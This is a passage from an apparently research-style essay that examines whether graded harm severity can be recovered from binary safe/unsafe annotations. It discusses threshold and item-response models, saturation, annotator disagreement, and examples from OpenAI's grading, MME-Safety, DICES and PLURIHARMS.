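A grade of "high" can mean either an unlikely grave harm or a likely moderate one, so nobody can infer the severity from the grade. An extremely unlikely catastrophe fits the descriptions of both the lowest and highest levels.

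On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from OpenAI's older model o3 had moderate or high grades, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI describes this as a reduction in harm severity, but at least some of the improvement is probably in likelihood. An answer that leaves out the laboratory procedure makes an outbreak less likely, but an outbreak would be just as deadly. The two models also differ in ways other than their safety training.

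OpenAI also asked people to rate answers as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. GPT-5 Thinking gave half as many plainly unsafe answers as o3, which OpenAI takes as further evidence that its mistakes are less severe. However, "borderline" describes how close an answer is to the line between safe and unsafe, not how much harm it would do. Part of the drop also comes from GPT-5 Thinking making fewer mistakes overall, since the two unsafe groups together fell from about 15% of answers to 10%.

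The training reward also mixed severity with certainty. OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an answer with a safety score of 0 earned no reward. Severe violations and definite ones both scored 0, so a trivial answer that clearly broke the rules could earn the same reward as instructions for building a bomb.

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,801 image-text pairs for testing models that accept both. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score requests from 0 to 10 by how bad the consequences would be if someone carried them out, without considering likelihood. A score of 0 means no harm, 1 to 3 minor and reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but non-fatal harm, and 7 to 10 death or disaster. The average score is 5.08, with 22.9% of the pairs in the low band, 46.2% in the middle band and 30.8% in the high band. A request for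 information on developing a nuclear weapon scored 10, and a question about improper ways to make money in a bar scored 3.

These cut-offs reflect one view of how to weigh the number of victims against the permanence of the damage. The refunded scam from the earlier example would fall in the low band because its harm is reversible, and the false medical advice would fall in the middle band.

GPT-4o scored only plainly worded versions of each request, and more disguised versions received the same scores. This is reasonable if severity depends on consequences, since disguising a request for a weapon doesn't make the weapon less deadly. The disguised versions also show that a request can become harder to detect without becoming less severe. The models that Shi and colleagues tested generally refused less often as the text became more disguised, although the severity scores had not changed.

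To check the scores, 35 people labelled 20 samples each, and GPT-4o's severity level matched the majority answer 93.89% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.901. Agreement was far lower among the annotators who graded Instagram comments for cyberbullying, but telling mild bullying from moderate bullying is harder than telling a bar trick from a nuclear weapon, and single opinions vary more than a majority vote. The high agreement is better evidence for the three broad bands than for a difference between, say, 7 and 8.

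The models' behaviour did not follow these bands closely. They gave harmful answers to 30.59% of low-severity requests, 23.16% of medium ones and 23.73% of high ones. Whether a model answered safely was therefore little help in distinguishing a request that could ruin someone's finances from one that could kill someone.

Shi and colleagues also scored the models' answers from 0 to 10, but by a different standard. Answers that give instructions score higher when the steps are more specific and usable. A precise guide to cheating customers in a bar could therefore score higher than a vague account of how to make a nerve agent, even though the request for the nerve agent would score higher than the request for the bar guide.

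### Can one scale be converted into another?

The systems differ in what their levels measure and in whether likelihood is included.

| System | Scale | What raises the level | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's hateful conduct policy | Two tiers | Type of attack | Left out |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0 to 7 | Type of content, graphic detail, approval, instructions | Left out |
| Google Cloud's severity score | 0 to 1, in four levels | Size of the possible harm | Separate score |
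| OpenAI's harm grades | Four levels | Consequences and how likely they are | Included |
| MME-Safety, requests | 0 to 10 | Consequences if someone carries out the request | Left out |
| MME-Safety, answers | 0 to 10 | For instructions, how specific and usable they are | No separate score |

Meta, Azure and OpenAI use intent differently. Meta considers it when deciding whether a post breaks the rules, since people may repeat a slur to condemn it or use one about themselves. In Azure, intent can raise the severity level. Level 4 for hate includes insults meant to hurt, and level 7 includes the intent to commit a hate crime. OpenAI classifies the user's intent separately, as benign, malicious or unclear, and reports the harm grades for each group.

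Converting between scales is easy when one is a coarser version of the other. Microsoft, for example, turns levels 4 and 5 into a 4, although the original level can't then be recovered. Two organisations may also rank the same texts in different orders. Meta puts a text that denies the Holocaust in Tier 1. It would put a text that says one race is superior and should therefore live apart from the others in the less severe Tier 2, which covers calls for segregation. Microsoft rates the denial as medium and the second text as high, the level it gives to claims of superiority that justify segregation. No conversion that preserves order can therefore turn Microsoft's levels into Meta's tiers.

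Other scales grade different things. The request about developing a nuclear weapon scores 10 in MME-Safety, but a policy on hateful conduct wouldn't cover it. OpenAI's grade would depend on the model's answer, and a plain refusal should count as negligible.

Because of these differences, anyone testing severity scores inferred from binary labels has to choose a standard first. A score that ranks the Holocaust denial above the call for segregation agrees with Meta's tiers but conflicts with Microsoft's levels.

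## When can degrees be recovered from yes-or-no answers in principle?

Even if everyone agrees on a standard, so that each text has a single severity *s* that annotators can perceive, their yes-or-no labels may not be enough to work out *s*. Whether they are depends on why annotators give different answers. The simplest explanation is the threshold model.

### From cut-offs to a yes-rate

In the threshold model, each annotator has a personal cut-off *c* and answers "unsafe" whenever *s* is above it. One annotator might flag any insult, and another only threats. Suppose the cut-offs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of *t* and a standard deviation (or spread) of σ. The yes-rate is then the share of annotators whose cut-offs lie below *s*:

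$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(c < s) = \Phi\left(\frac{s-t}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model of paired offences. Half of the annotators flag a text whose severity equals *t*, and 84% flag a text that is one σ worse. The formula also works backwards:

$$s = t + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{yes-rate})$$

If *t* is 0 and σ is 1, a text that 84% of annotators call unsafe has a severity of about 1. We can calculate this degree from the split among the annotators, even though none of them rated the text's severity.

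Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, have used similar reasoning since the nineteenth century. In a detection experiment, a person repeatedly says whether they can see a faint light. The share of yes answers rises with brightness along an S-shaped curve, called the psychometric function, which often has the same formula as the threshold model. Luchetti (2024) explains in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* that Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus. Gustav Fechner then treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation and added these steps up to make a scale.

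Safety researchers can't set the severity of a text the way an experimenter sets the brightness of a light, because severity is what they are trying to find. So they don't know, as the experimenter does, where each answer belongs on the curve.

Educational testing is a closer match, since a student's ability is as hidden as a text's severity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review the models that psychologists use to infer ability from right and wrong answers. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a student of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* with probability

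$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

To apply this to safety labels, we can replace the student with a text and the question with an annotator. θ is then the text's severity, *b* is the annotator's cut-off, and an "unsafe" label takes the place of a correct answer. The model assumes that only one hidden quantity affects the answers and that, once this quantity is fixed, the annotators' answers are independent of each other.

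Item response models are useful when different annotators see different texts. The 70 or so BeaverTails workers made about 4,800 annotations each on average, which is plenty for estimating how strict each worker is. A text that three lenient workers all flagged is probably worse than one that three strict workers all flagged, although both have a yes-rate of 100%. This correction requires knowing who gave each label.

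Ranking texts by severity takes weaker assumptions than measuring how far apart they are in severity. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) assume only that each rater perceives severity in their own way and that higher perceived severity never makes a high rating less likely. They don't assume a bell curve or a scale common to all raters. If the same pool of annotators labels every text, and nothing except severity affects the answers, then a more severe text can't have a lower yes-rate. Sorting texts by yes-rate would therefore put them in order of severity, apart from ties.

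In *DisaBench* (2026), which evaluates language models for harms related to disability, four annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Annotators who share a scale but have different cut-offs would produce this pattern. However, the correlation is between averages over whole categories. On individual prompts, agreement about severity was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.43 and 0.56.

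The threshold model also predicts that annotators will disagree most about texts near a cut-off. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. In the test set, annotators disagreed about 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. If the three labels are bands on one scale, offensive posts should be the most disputed, because their band has a cut-off on each side. But the same pattern could appear if "offensive" were the vaguest of the three words, so it doesn't establish that annotators were judging severity.

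### Why the worst texts look alike

Even if the threshold model is exactly right, yes-rates are nearly useless for telling very harmful texts apart. The table assumes that *t* is 0 and σ is 1, and that researchers know both.

| Severity | Yes-rate | Chance that five annotators all say "unsafe" | Information per answer | Annotators needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% | 0.64 | About 6 |
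| 1 | 84% | 42% | 0.44 | About 9 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 89% | 0.13 | About 31 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.3% | 0.015 | About 275 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.98% | 0.0006 | About 7,100 |

Going from severity 0 to 1 raises the yes-rate by 34 percentage points, but going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.13 points, a flattening called saturation. With five annotators, texts at severity 3 and 4 will almost always get five yes votes each. The yes-rate also flattens well below the average cut-off, where mildly rude texts and entirely harmless ones both get almost no yes votes.

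The information column gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation helps to estimate an unknown quantity:

$$I(s) = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\sigma^2\,\Phi(z)\,[1-\Phi(z)]}, \qquad z = \frac{s-t}{\sigma}$$

where φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The information is high when a small change in severity would noticeably change the yes-rate. With *n* independent answers, the standard error of the estimated severity is about 1/√(*nI*), so a standard error of 0.5 takes about 4/*I* annotators. That is not a demanding target, because an error of 0.5 is half the distance between neighbouring rows of the table.

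For severe texts, even these numbers of annotators are too low, because the standard error formula is an approximation that works poorly when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 275 annotators judge a text at severity 3, there is a 69% chance that all of them will say "unsafe". The severity that best fits a unanimous vote is infinite, so researchers could tell that the text is probably well above the cut-off, but not how far above.

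Careless answers make saturation worse. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, a study of visual detection tasks, assumes that people answer at random on 2% of trials because of inattention or a slip of the finger. Half of these answers are "no", so the yes-rate can't rise above 99% however strong the stimulus is. If safety annotators were equally careless, the yes-rate would be 98.9% at severity 3 and 99.0% at severity 4. The number of annotators needed at severity 3 would rise from about 275 to about 2,400, because most of the "safe" votes would be slips.

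Near the cut-off, by contrast, yes-or-no answers carry much of the information that numerical severity ratings would. If annotators gave numerical ratings with random errors that had a standard deviation of 1, each rating would carry 1 unit of information. A yes-or-no answer about a text at the cut-off carries 0.64 units, almost two-thirds as much.

Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, proved a related result about filling in a large table of hidden numbers from yes-or-no observations. They found that reducing each observation to one bit loses almost nothing when the hidden numbers are about the same size as the random noise. In a test on film ratings from 1 to 5, their method performed better with one bit per rating than standard methods did with the full ratings. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the hidden numbers grow relative to the noise, and with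 normal noise the bound on the error grows exponentially. The guarantee is therefore weak for the worst texts when their severity is several σ above the cut-off.

### Different severities, identical labels

More annotators can, in principle, overcome saturation. Other problems remain even with unlimited annotators, because different severities can produce exactly the same yes-rates.

Yes-or-no labels don't determine the distances between severities. If we apply a formula that preserves order, such as replacing *s* with *e*ˢ, to both the severities and the cut-offs, every label stays the same because each text stays on the same side of each annotator's cut-off. But the equally spaced severities 0, 1, 2 and 3 become about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, with each step larger than the last.

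*Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) describes the same difficulty for models that don't assume a particular response curve. The threshold model avoids it by assuming that the cut-offs follow a normal distribution on the original scale. After the change to *e*ˢ, their distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of very high cut-offs. The equal steps therefore depend on the assumption of a normal distribution, which can't be checked from the labels.

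The unit and zero point are arbitrary, as on any interval scale. Chen, Li and colleagues note that item response models need a convention to fix both.

Replacing *s* with *e*ˢ is a more serious problem because it can reverse which of two averages is higher. The earlier comparison of two chatbots had the same weakness, since its result depended on the number chosen for a severe answer.

Economists have argued about this problem in research on happiness, where people choose answers such as "very happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that standard methods can't establish which of two groups is happier on average unless happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both. Otherwise a rescaling of this kind can reverse the result. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing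 Research?*, respond by examining how serious the threat is. A rescaling that is mathematically possible may still be implausible, but this defence is weak for harm, since the fines Facebook users set for harmful content rose roughly exponentially along the ranking.

Psychophysicists have a similar problem even though they can control the stimulus. Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026), in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, show that people's ability to tell stimuli apart depends on both how sensation grows with the stimulus and how noisy the sensation is. For example, sensation may rise in proportion to the stimulus, with noise equal to 10% of the sensation, or it may rise with the logarithm of the stimulus, with constant noise of 0.1. In both cases the smallest change people would notice is 10% of the stimulus, so experiments that measure just noticeable differences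 can't distinguish the two.

Aguilar and colleagues get better results with a different yes-or-no question. In their simulations, observers see three clearly visible stimuli and say whether the difference between one pair is larger than the difference between another. These answers recovered the correct shape of the scale in most cases, but not when sensation rose very steeply and the noise was large. Yes-or-no answers can therefore carry information about distances if the question is about distances, which "Is this text unsafe?" is not.

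Psychologists disagree about how much to trust scales that depend on an assumed pattern of errors. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) argues that all the information about distances in an item response model comes from the assumed distribution of random error, the part researchers know least about. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), whom Michell was answering, defend the models by arguing that people's answers contain error and that researchers need probabilities to deal with it. Errors do occur, but that doesn't establish that they follow the curve in the model.

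Researchers can test part of the assumption. Under the Rasch model, the difference in log-odds between two texts (the logarithm of the chance of "unsafe" divided by the chance of "safe") is the same for every annotator, strict or lenient. If the difference is large for strict annotators but small for lenient ones, the model is wrong. Passing this test is only modest evidence for the assumption, because Michell reports an experiment in which people's answers to attitude statements fitted a model of the same general family almost perfectly, even though the statements had an order of meaning but no known distances between them.

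Ambiguous texts cause a more serious problem, because they can upset the order as well as the distances. Thurstone's model gives each offence its own spread, and some texts too will divide people more than others. Suppose that a clearly worded insult has severity 1 and a spread of 1, while a veiled threat has severity 2 and a spread of 2 because readers interpret it so differently. If the average cut-off is 0, the yes-rates are

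$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-0}{1}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{2-0}{2}\right) = \Phi(1) \approx 0.84$$

The threat is twice as far above the cut-off as the insult, but both texts have a yes-rate of 84%. Asking more annotators would only measure the 84% more precisely. If the threat were more ambiguous, with a spread of 4, its yes-rate would fall to 69%, and it would rank below the insult.

Annotation data contains many such texts. Oesterling and colleagues give examples of high disagreement between AI annotators, including users who ask for unsafe content as part of a hypothetical scenario and answers that decline a request but explain how to search for the information. Here, annotators may agree about how bad the harm would be but disagree about whether the answer counts as providing harmful content.

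The last problem arises when annotators never disagree. If they all apply the same policy without error, σ is 0 and the yes-rate jumps from 0% to 100% at *t*. A text just above *t* then gets the same labels as one far above it, so we can recover only which side of *t* each text is on.

### The cost of clear guidelines

Perfect annotators would make severity impossible to infer, an effect familiar to researchers who work with binary measurements. In the problem that Davenport and colleagues study, many very different tables of hidden numbers fit the same yes-or-no observations if there is no noise, and adding noise makes it possible to estimate the numbers. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) calls random offsets of this kind indispensable for the problem. *Measurement and Mind* discusses the psychological version, the "Rasch paradox",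 in which removing all the error from a Rasch scale would reduce it from an interval scale to an ordinal one.

Random offsets help because they vary the cut-off. If a text's severity is 1 and the cut-off is always 0, the answer is always "unsafe". If the cut-off varies, the share of cut-offs that the text exceeds depends on how severe it is. Annotators with different personal standards supply this variation naturally.

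People who write annotation guidelines usually want to remove this variation. Mishra and colleagues distinguish crowd raters, who report how harmful something seems to them, from trained raters, who apply detailed rules. Rules are the better choice for a company that needs to enforce one policy fairly, and BeaverTails had good reason to select workers whose test answers matched the researchers' own. But the more closely annotators follow the same rules, the less we can learn about degree from their disagreements.

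For a text of severity 1 and an average cut-off of 0, the effect of the spread looks like this:

| Spread of cut-offs (σ) | Yes-rate | Annotators needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.997% | About 440 |
| 1 | 84% | About 9 |
| 10 | 54% | About 630 |

Some disagreement is therefore useful, but too much is as bad as too little, because the text's severity barely affects the vote when cut-offs vary enormously. *A Majorization-Minimization Gauss-Newton Method for 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2023) reports the same pattern in simulations with 1,000-by-1,000 tables. Every method tested gave poor estimates when the noise was very low or very high.

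Clear guidelines make annotators more consistent, which helps locate texts close to the cut-off. For a text exactly at the cut-off, reducing the spread from 1 to 0.25 makes each answer 16 times as informative. However, consistent annotators provide almost no information about how far beyond the cut-off the worst texts are.

Training also changes why annotators still disagree. Detailed rules can bring their personal cut-offs together, but annotators may still not know who sent a message or whether it was a joke. Once the cut-offs are nearly identical, most split votes will come from ambiguous texts, gaps in the policy and mistakes. Severity scores calculated from these yes-rates with the threshold formula would then mostly reflect confusion about the texts.

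### One stored label per text

Many datasets store only one label per text, so they have no yes-rate. The formula can't turn a single "unsafe" into a degree, but a classifier can pool similar texts. If 840 of 1,000 similar insults are labeled "unsafe", a well-calibrated classifier will give a new insult of the same kind a probability of about 0.84 of being labeled "unsafe".

Davenport and colleagues showed that pooling can make a single yes-or-no observation for each entry in a table enough to estimate all the hidden numbers, provided that the numbers follow a small set of common patterns. For texts, this would mean assuming that a limited number of features determine severity. They also found that estimating the probability of a yes can require weaker conditions than estimating the hidden number behind it. With the logistic curve of the Rasch model, for instance, their guarantee for the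 probabilities holds however large the hidden numbers are.

A safety classifier may learn the probability of an "unsafe" label almost perfectly, but converting that probability into severity still requires the threshold formula and all its assumptions. Saturation, arbitrary distances and ambiguity affect the pooled estimate just as they affect a real yes-rate.

Pooling also creates an ambiguity. All 1,000 insults might have severity 1, so that 84% of annotators would flag each one. Or 840 might be obviously unsafe and 160 obviously harmless, and the classifier hasn't learned to tell them apart. One label per text can't distinguish these cases, but adding a second annotator for each text could, because two annotators would agree on about 73% of the texts in the first case and all of them in the second.

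The single label is often a majority vote, which makes the conversion less accurate. For an odd number of annotators, the majority says "unsafe" when the text's severity exceeds the middle one of their cut-offs. That middle cut-off varies less than the individual cut-offs, so saturation begins at a lower severity. For a text of severity 1, an individual annotator says "unsafe" 84% of the time, but a majority of five says it 97% of the time. Someone who treated the 97% as an individual annotator's yes-rate would calculate a severity of about 1.9 instead of 1.

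*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this effect for classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a text's features. In the paper's basic model, training on majority votes gives the features the correct relative weights, so the classifier still orders the texts correctly. But it makes all the weights too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. Training on all the individual labels avoids this if the model describes the annotators accurately. If it doesn't, majority votes can be safer for deciding between "safe" and "unsafe", but they are still poor for estimating degrees because the exaggeration depends on the number of annotators, which the dataset may not record.

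### What several cut-offs add

Labels are much more informative when annotators judge each text under several policies that differ in strictness. Suppose three policies forbid the same kinds of content but have cut-offs at severities 1, 2 and 3, and annotators apply each policy perfectly. A text at 1.5 breaks only the strictest policy, a text at 2.5 breaks two, and a text at 3.5 breaks all three. Counting the violations puts the texts in the right order, and this requires neither a bell curve nor disagreement among annotators. In general, *k* cut-offs sort texts into *k* + 1 ordered bands.

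The bands have an order but no known widths. The labels would be the same if the lenient policy's cut-off were at 30 and the text at 3.5 were at 35. If annotators also vary, researchers can estimate the distances between cut-offs in units of that variation. *Autocorrelation in category judgement* describes a version of Thurstone's model that places several cut-offs on one scale, using the standard deviation as the unit. The estimated distances depend on the assumption that the variation is normally distributed.

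A second cut-off can also separate an ambiguous text from a clear one. The insult and the veiled threat both had a yes-rate of 84% when the average cut-off was 0. Under a more lenient policy with an average cut-off of 2, the results differ:

| Text | Severity | Spread | Yes-rate with cut-off 0 | Yes-rate with cut-off 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear insult | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Veiled threat | 2 | 2 | 84% | 50% |

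Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the values of Φ⁻¹ for the two yes-rates, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ the average cut-offs. Solving the threshold formula for both unknowns gives

$$\sigma = \frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad s = t_1 + \sigma z_1$$

For the threat, *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so its spread and severity are both 2. The calculation requires either knowing the distance between the two cut-offs or using that distance as the unit. It also assumes that the threat is equally ambiguous under both policies.

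Using several cut-offs also reduces saturation, because at least one is likely to be near each text's severity. With a spread of 1 and a single cut-off at 0, researchers need about 275 answers to estimate a severity of 3 with a standard error of 0.5. They need only about 12 if they divide the answers evenly among cut-offs at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Comparing stricter and looser guard models can have a similar effect, and so can asking annotators a series of questions about increasingly serious features of a text, as in the hate speech research that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) build on in *Rating the Raters*.

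All of this requires the policies to differ only in strictness. If they do, and annotators make no mistakes, any text that breaks a lenient policy also breaks every stricter one. Real policies often differ in other ways too. For example, Meta's tiers and Microsoft's levels rank Holocaust denial and calls for segregation in opposite orders. Combining labels from two such policies would not place the texts on a common scale.

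Researchers can check for such conflicts by having people label the same texts under each policy. Labels from separate datasets are much less useful for this. If 30% of the texts in one dataset are labeled unsafe and 60% in another, the second may have a stricter policy or may contain worse texts.

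## Does annotator disagreement carry information about severity?

If annotators judge the same severity against different cut-offs, how they split shows roughly how severe a text is. But they may also split because one of them misread the text, because its meaning is unclear, or because they rank harms differently. The threshold formula converts all of these splits into severities in the same way, so its estimate is right only if the split came from different cut-offs.

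### What a split vote means

One long-standing approach treats disagreement as error. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene assumed that every item has one true class, which observers sometimes report wrongly. To use their method on safety labels, we start with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each text. Comparing each annotator's labels with these answers gives an estimate of how often that person misses unsafe texts and flags safe ones. We then use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each text is unsafe, and repeat both steps until the numbers settle. If π is the share of texts that are truly unsafe and annotators err independently, the odds for one text are

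$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_j\frac{P(\text{vote}_j\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{vote}_j\mid\text{safe})}$$

where the product runs over the annotators *j*. Suppose half of all texts are unsafe, one annotator is right 95% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. If the reliable annotator says "safe" and the other two say "unsafe", the odds are (0.05/0.95) × (0.6/0.4)² ≈ 0.12, a probability of about 11%. The method overrules the majority.

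This probability is our confidence that a text belongs in the unsafe class, and with enough annotators it approaches 0 or 1 for almost every text. If 100 annotators are each right 70% of the time and 60 of them call a text unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe are about 23 million to one. A text with 95 "unsafe" votes also gets a probability of almost 1. The threshold model would rank the second text well above the first, but Dawid and Skene's method treats them alike. Their method can represent a strict annotator as someone who often flags safe texts, but only by making that person equally likely to flag every safe text, whether it is a harmless recipe or a borderline insult.

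Other researchers think much disagreement reflects real differences between people. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty reject the assumption that each item has a single correct label, and treat disagreement as a signal about the annotator, the content and the question. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank prefers the term "variation", since several labels may be reasonable for one text. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant report that safety annotations contradict one another and that existing ways of combining them don't remove the contradiction.

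*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% said "unsafe", compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that a history of racist violence makes Black Americans more sensitive to the subject. Dawid and Skene's method would probably count the 35 "safe" answers as mistakes.

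A generally lower cut-off for answering yes among Black raters is unlikely to explain the gap, because race alone made no clear difference to answers across the dataset. The gap seems specific to this conversation, although the researchers picked it as an illustration and each group was small. If Black and White raters do see different severities here, the yes-rate depends on the panel's racial makeup, and would range from 36% for an all-White panel with these views to 70% for an all-Black one.

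*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether disagreement follows group membership by dividing the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a ratio of 1.12 for Black raters of AI-generated images, so they agreed more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio doesn't show how their judgments differed from those of outsiders. The members of a group may share a lower cut-off, so that they flag more images but rank them by severity as everyone else does. One severity scale can then serve all groups. Or they may rank the images differently, in which case pooling the votes mixes several scales into one.

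*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) argues that the meaning of disagreement depends on the instructions. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask people for their own opinions, so disagreement reveals a range of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, researchers ask people to apply a rule, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. The threshold formula needs differences in personal cut-offs, which appear mainly in descriptive annotation. But people who give their own opinions may also rank harms differently, so descriptive annotation doesn't guarantee that the formula works.

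It can be hard to tell which explanation applies even when the instructions are known. In Bisharat and colleagues' cyberbullying study, annotators followed a rubric that defined each severity level and gave one example of it. The researchers conclude that the remaining disagreement comes from the task's subjectivity and not from vague instructions. By Röttger and colleagues' reasoning, it could also come from gaps in the rubric, which distinguishes "mildly offensive" from "intense, offensive" language but leaves annotators to decide where one ends and the other begins.

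### Disagreement in the middle of the scale

Few datasets have enough ratings per item to show how disagreement changes with harm. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has 100 ratings for each of 150 requests to an AI assistant. The researchers had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing requests, at harm levels from 0 (harmless) to 1 (plainly harmful). In a series about firearms, the version at 0 asks how to buy a gun legally, the one at 0.5 asks about private sales with no questions asked, and the one at 1 asks for a guide to smuggling. An algorithm then chose the 150 requests, which cover varied topics and come mostly from the middle levels.

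A hundred Americans rated every request on a scale from 0 to 100 according to their own values, assuming the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about trafficking children marked the top. The rank correlation between the designed levels and the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean an identical order. People disagreed most about requests with designed levels of 0.4 to 0.8.

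The instructions to DeepSeek make the correlation harder to interpret. One way it could raise a request's level was by making a larger share of the public likely to find the request morally wrong. A level raised that way is partly a prediction of how many people will object, which is closer to a yes-rate than to severity.

There is also little data on disagreement above 0.8. Li and colleagues aimed to take only 3% of their requests, or four or five, from levels 0.9 and 1. Any scale with fixed ends also limits disagreement near those ends. If a request's ratings average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, their standard deviation can be as high as 50, which happens when half the raters answer 0 and the other half 100. If the ratings average 90, it can't exceed 30.

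The researchers found that features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings (measured by *R*²). Requests that involved direct physical danger tended to get higher ratings, while those that involved psychological or social harm tended to get lower ones. Traits of the raters, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits.

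Who does the rating can still matter despite these figures. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation is between requests. Two people with the same education and politics may also use the scale differently. When the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Individual differences were therefore consistent enough to predict, unlike random mistakes.

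Li and colleagues also tested the guard model WildGuard. Its confidence scores were off by 36.4 points on average, hardly better than the 38.6 points for random guesses. Scores can be that far off and still rank requests correctly, so this result is stronger evidence about the distances than about the order.

If disagreement peaks in the middle, we can't tell from disagreement alone which side of the peak a text is on. With yes-or-no labels, the chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree about a text with yes-rate *p* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the same for 20% and 80%. The table shows this for five invented texts, whose severities come from the threshold model with an average cut-off of 0 and a spread of 1.

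| Text | Yes-rate | Chance that two annotators disagree | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite complaint | 2% | 4% | −2.1 |
| Gentle teasing | 20% | 32% | −0.8 |
| Crude insult | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Slur | 80% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Death threat | 98% | 4% | 2.1 |

The third column alone doesn't distinguish the complaint from the death threat. The yes-rate does, because it rises with severity, although it saturates at the extremes. Graded ratings have the same problem, since a request that everyone rates between 10 and 30 can have exactly the same spread as one that everyone rates between 70 and 90.

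High disagreement is easier to interpret than low disagreement because, under the threshold model, the most disputed texts have a severity close to the average cut-off. But annotators can disagree just as much about an ambiguous text, whatever its severity.

### Yes-or-no answers and expert grades

A more direct test compares people's yes-or-no answers with separate judgments of harm. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides both for 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 American raters of varied ages and ethnic groups and removed 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation, answering yes, no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. In-house experts separately graded the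 harm in each conversation as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

This project was meant to preserve disagreement, but it still discarded some. In the combined data that Homan and colleagues analysed, the signs of an unreliable rater included disagreeing with others unusually often and repeatedly giving the same answer. The researchers checked suspicious raters by hand before removing them, but a rater with an extremely low cut-off would show both signs.

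Homan and colleagues related the raters' answers to the expert grades using 656 graded conversations, including some they added from a companion dataset with raters in the United States and India. They counted a rater's overall answer as "unsafe" if the rater answered "unsafe" to any question. Their statistical model is a version of the threshold model with two cut-offs, one between "safe" and "unsure" and another between "unsure" and "unsafe". It also allows for differences between raters and between conversations.

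The expert grade predicted the raters' answers. Homan and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.49 for the overall trend across the grades, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 1.74. White raters were 11 percentage points more likely to call an extreme conversation unsafe than a benign one. For Indigenous raters, the chance rose from 20% to 53%, but there were only ten of them.

The overall trend hides where the increase happens. Homan and colleagues' coefficients imply these chances that a White man with a college degree would call a typical conversation unsafe:

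| Expert grade | Chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Benign | 7% |
| Debatable | 20% |
| Moderate | 22% |
| Extreme | 18% |

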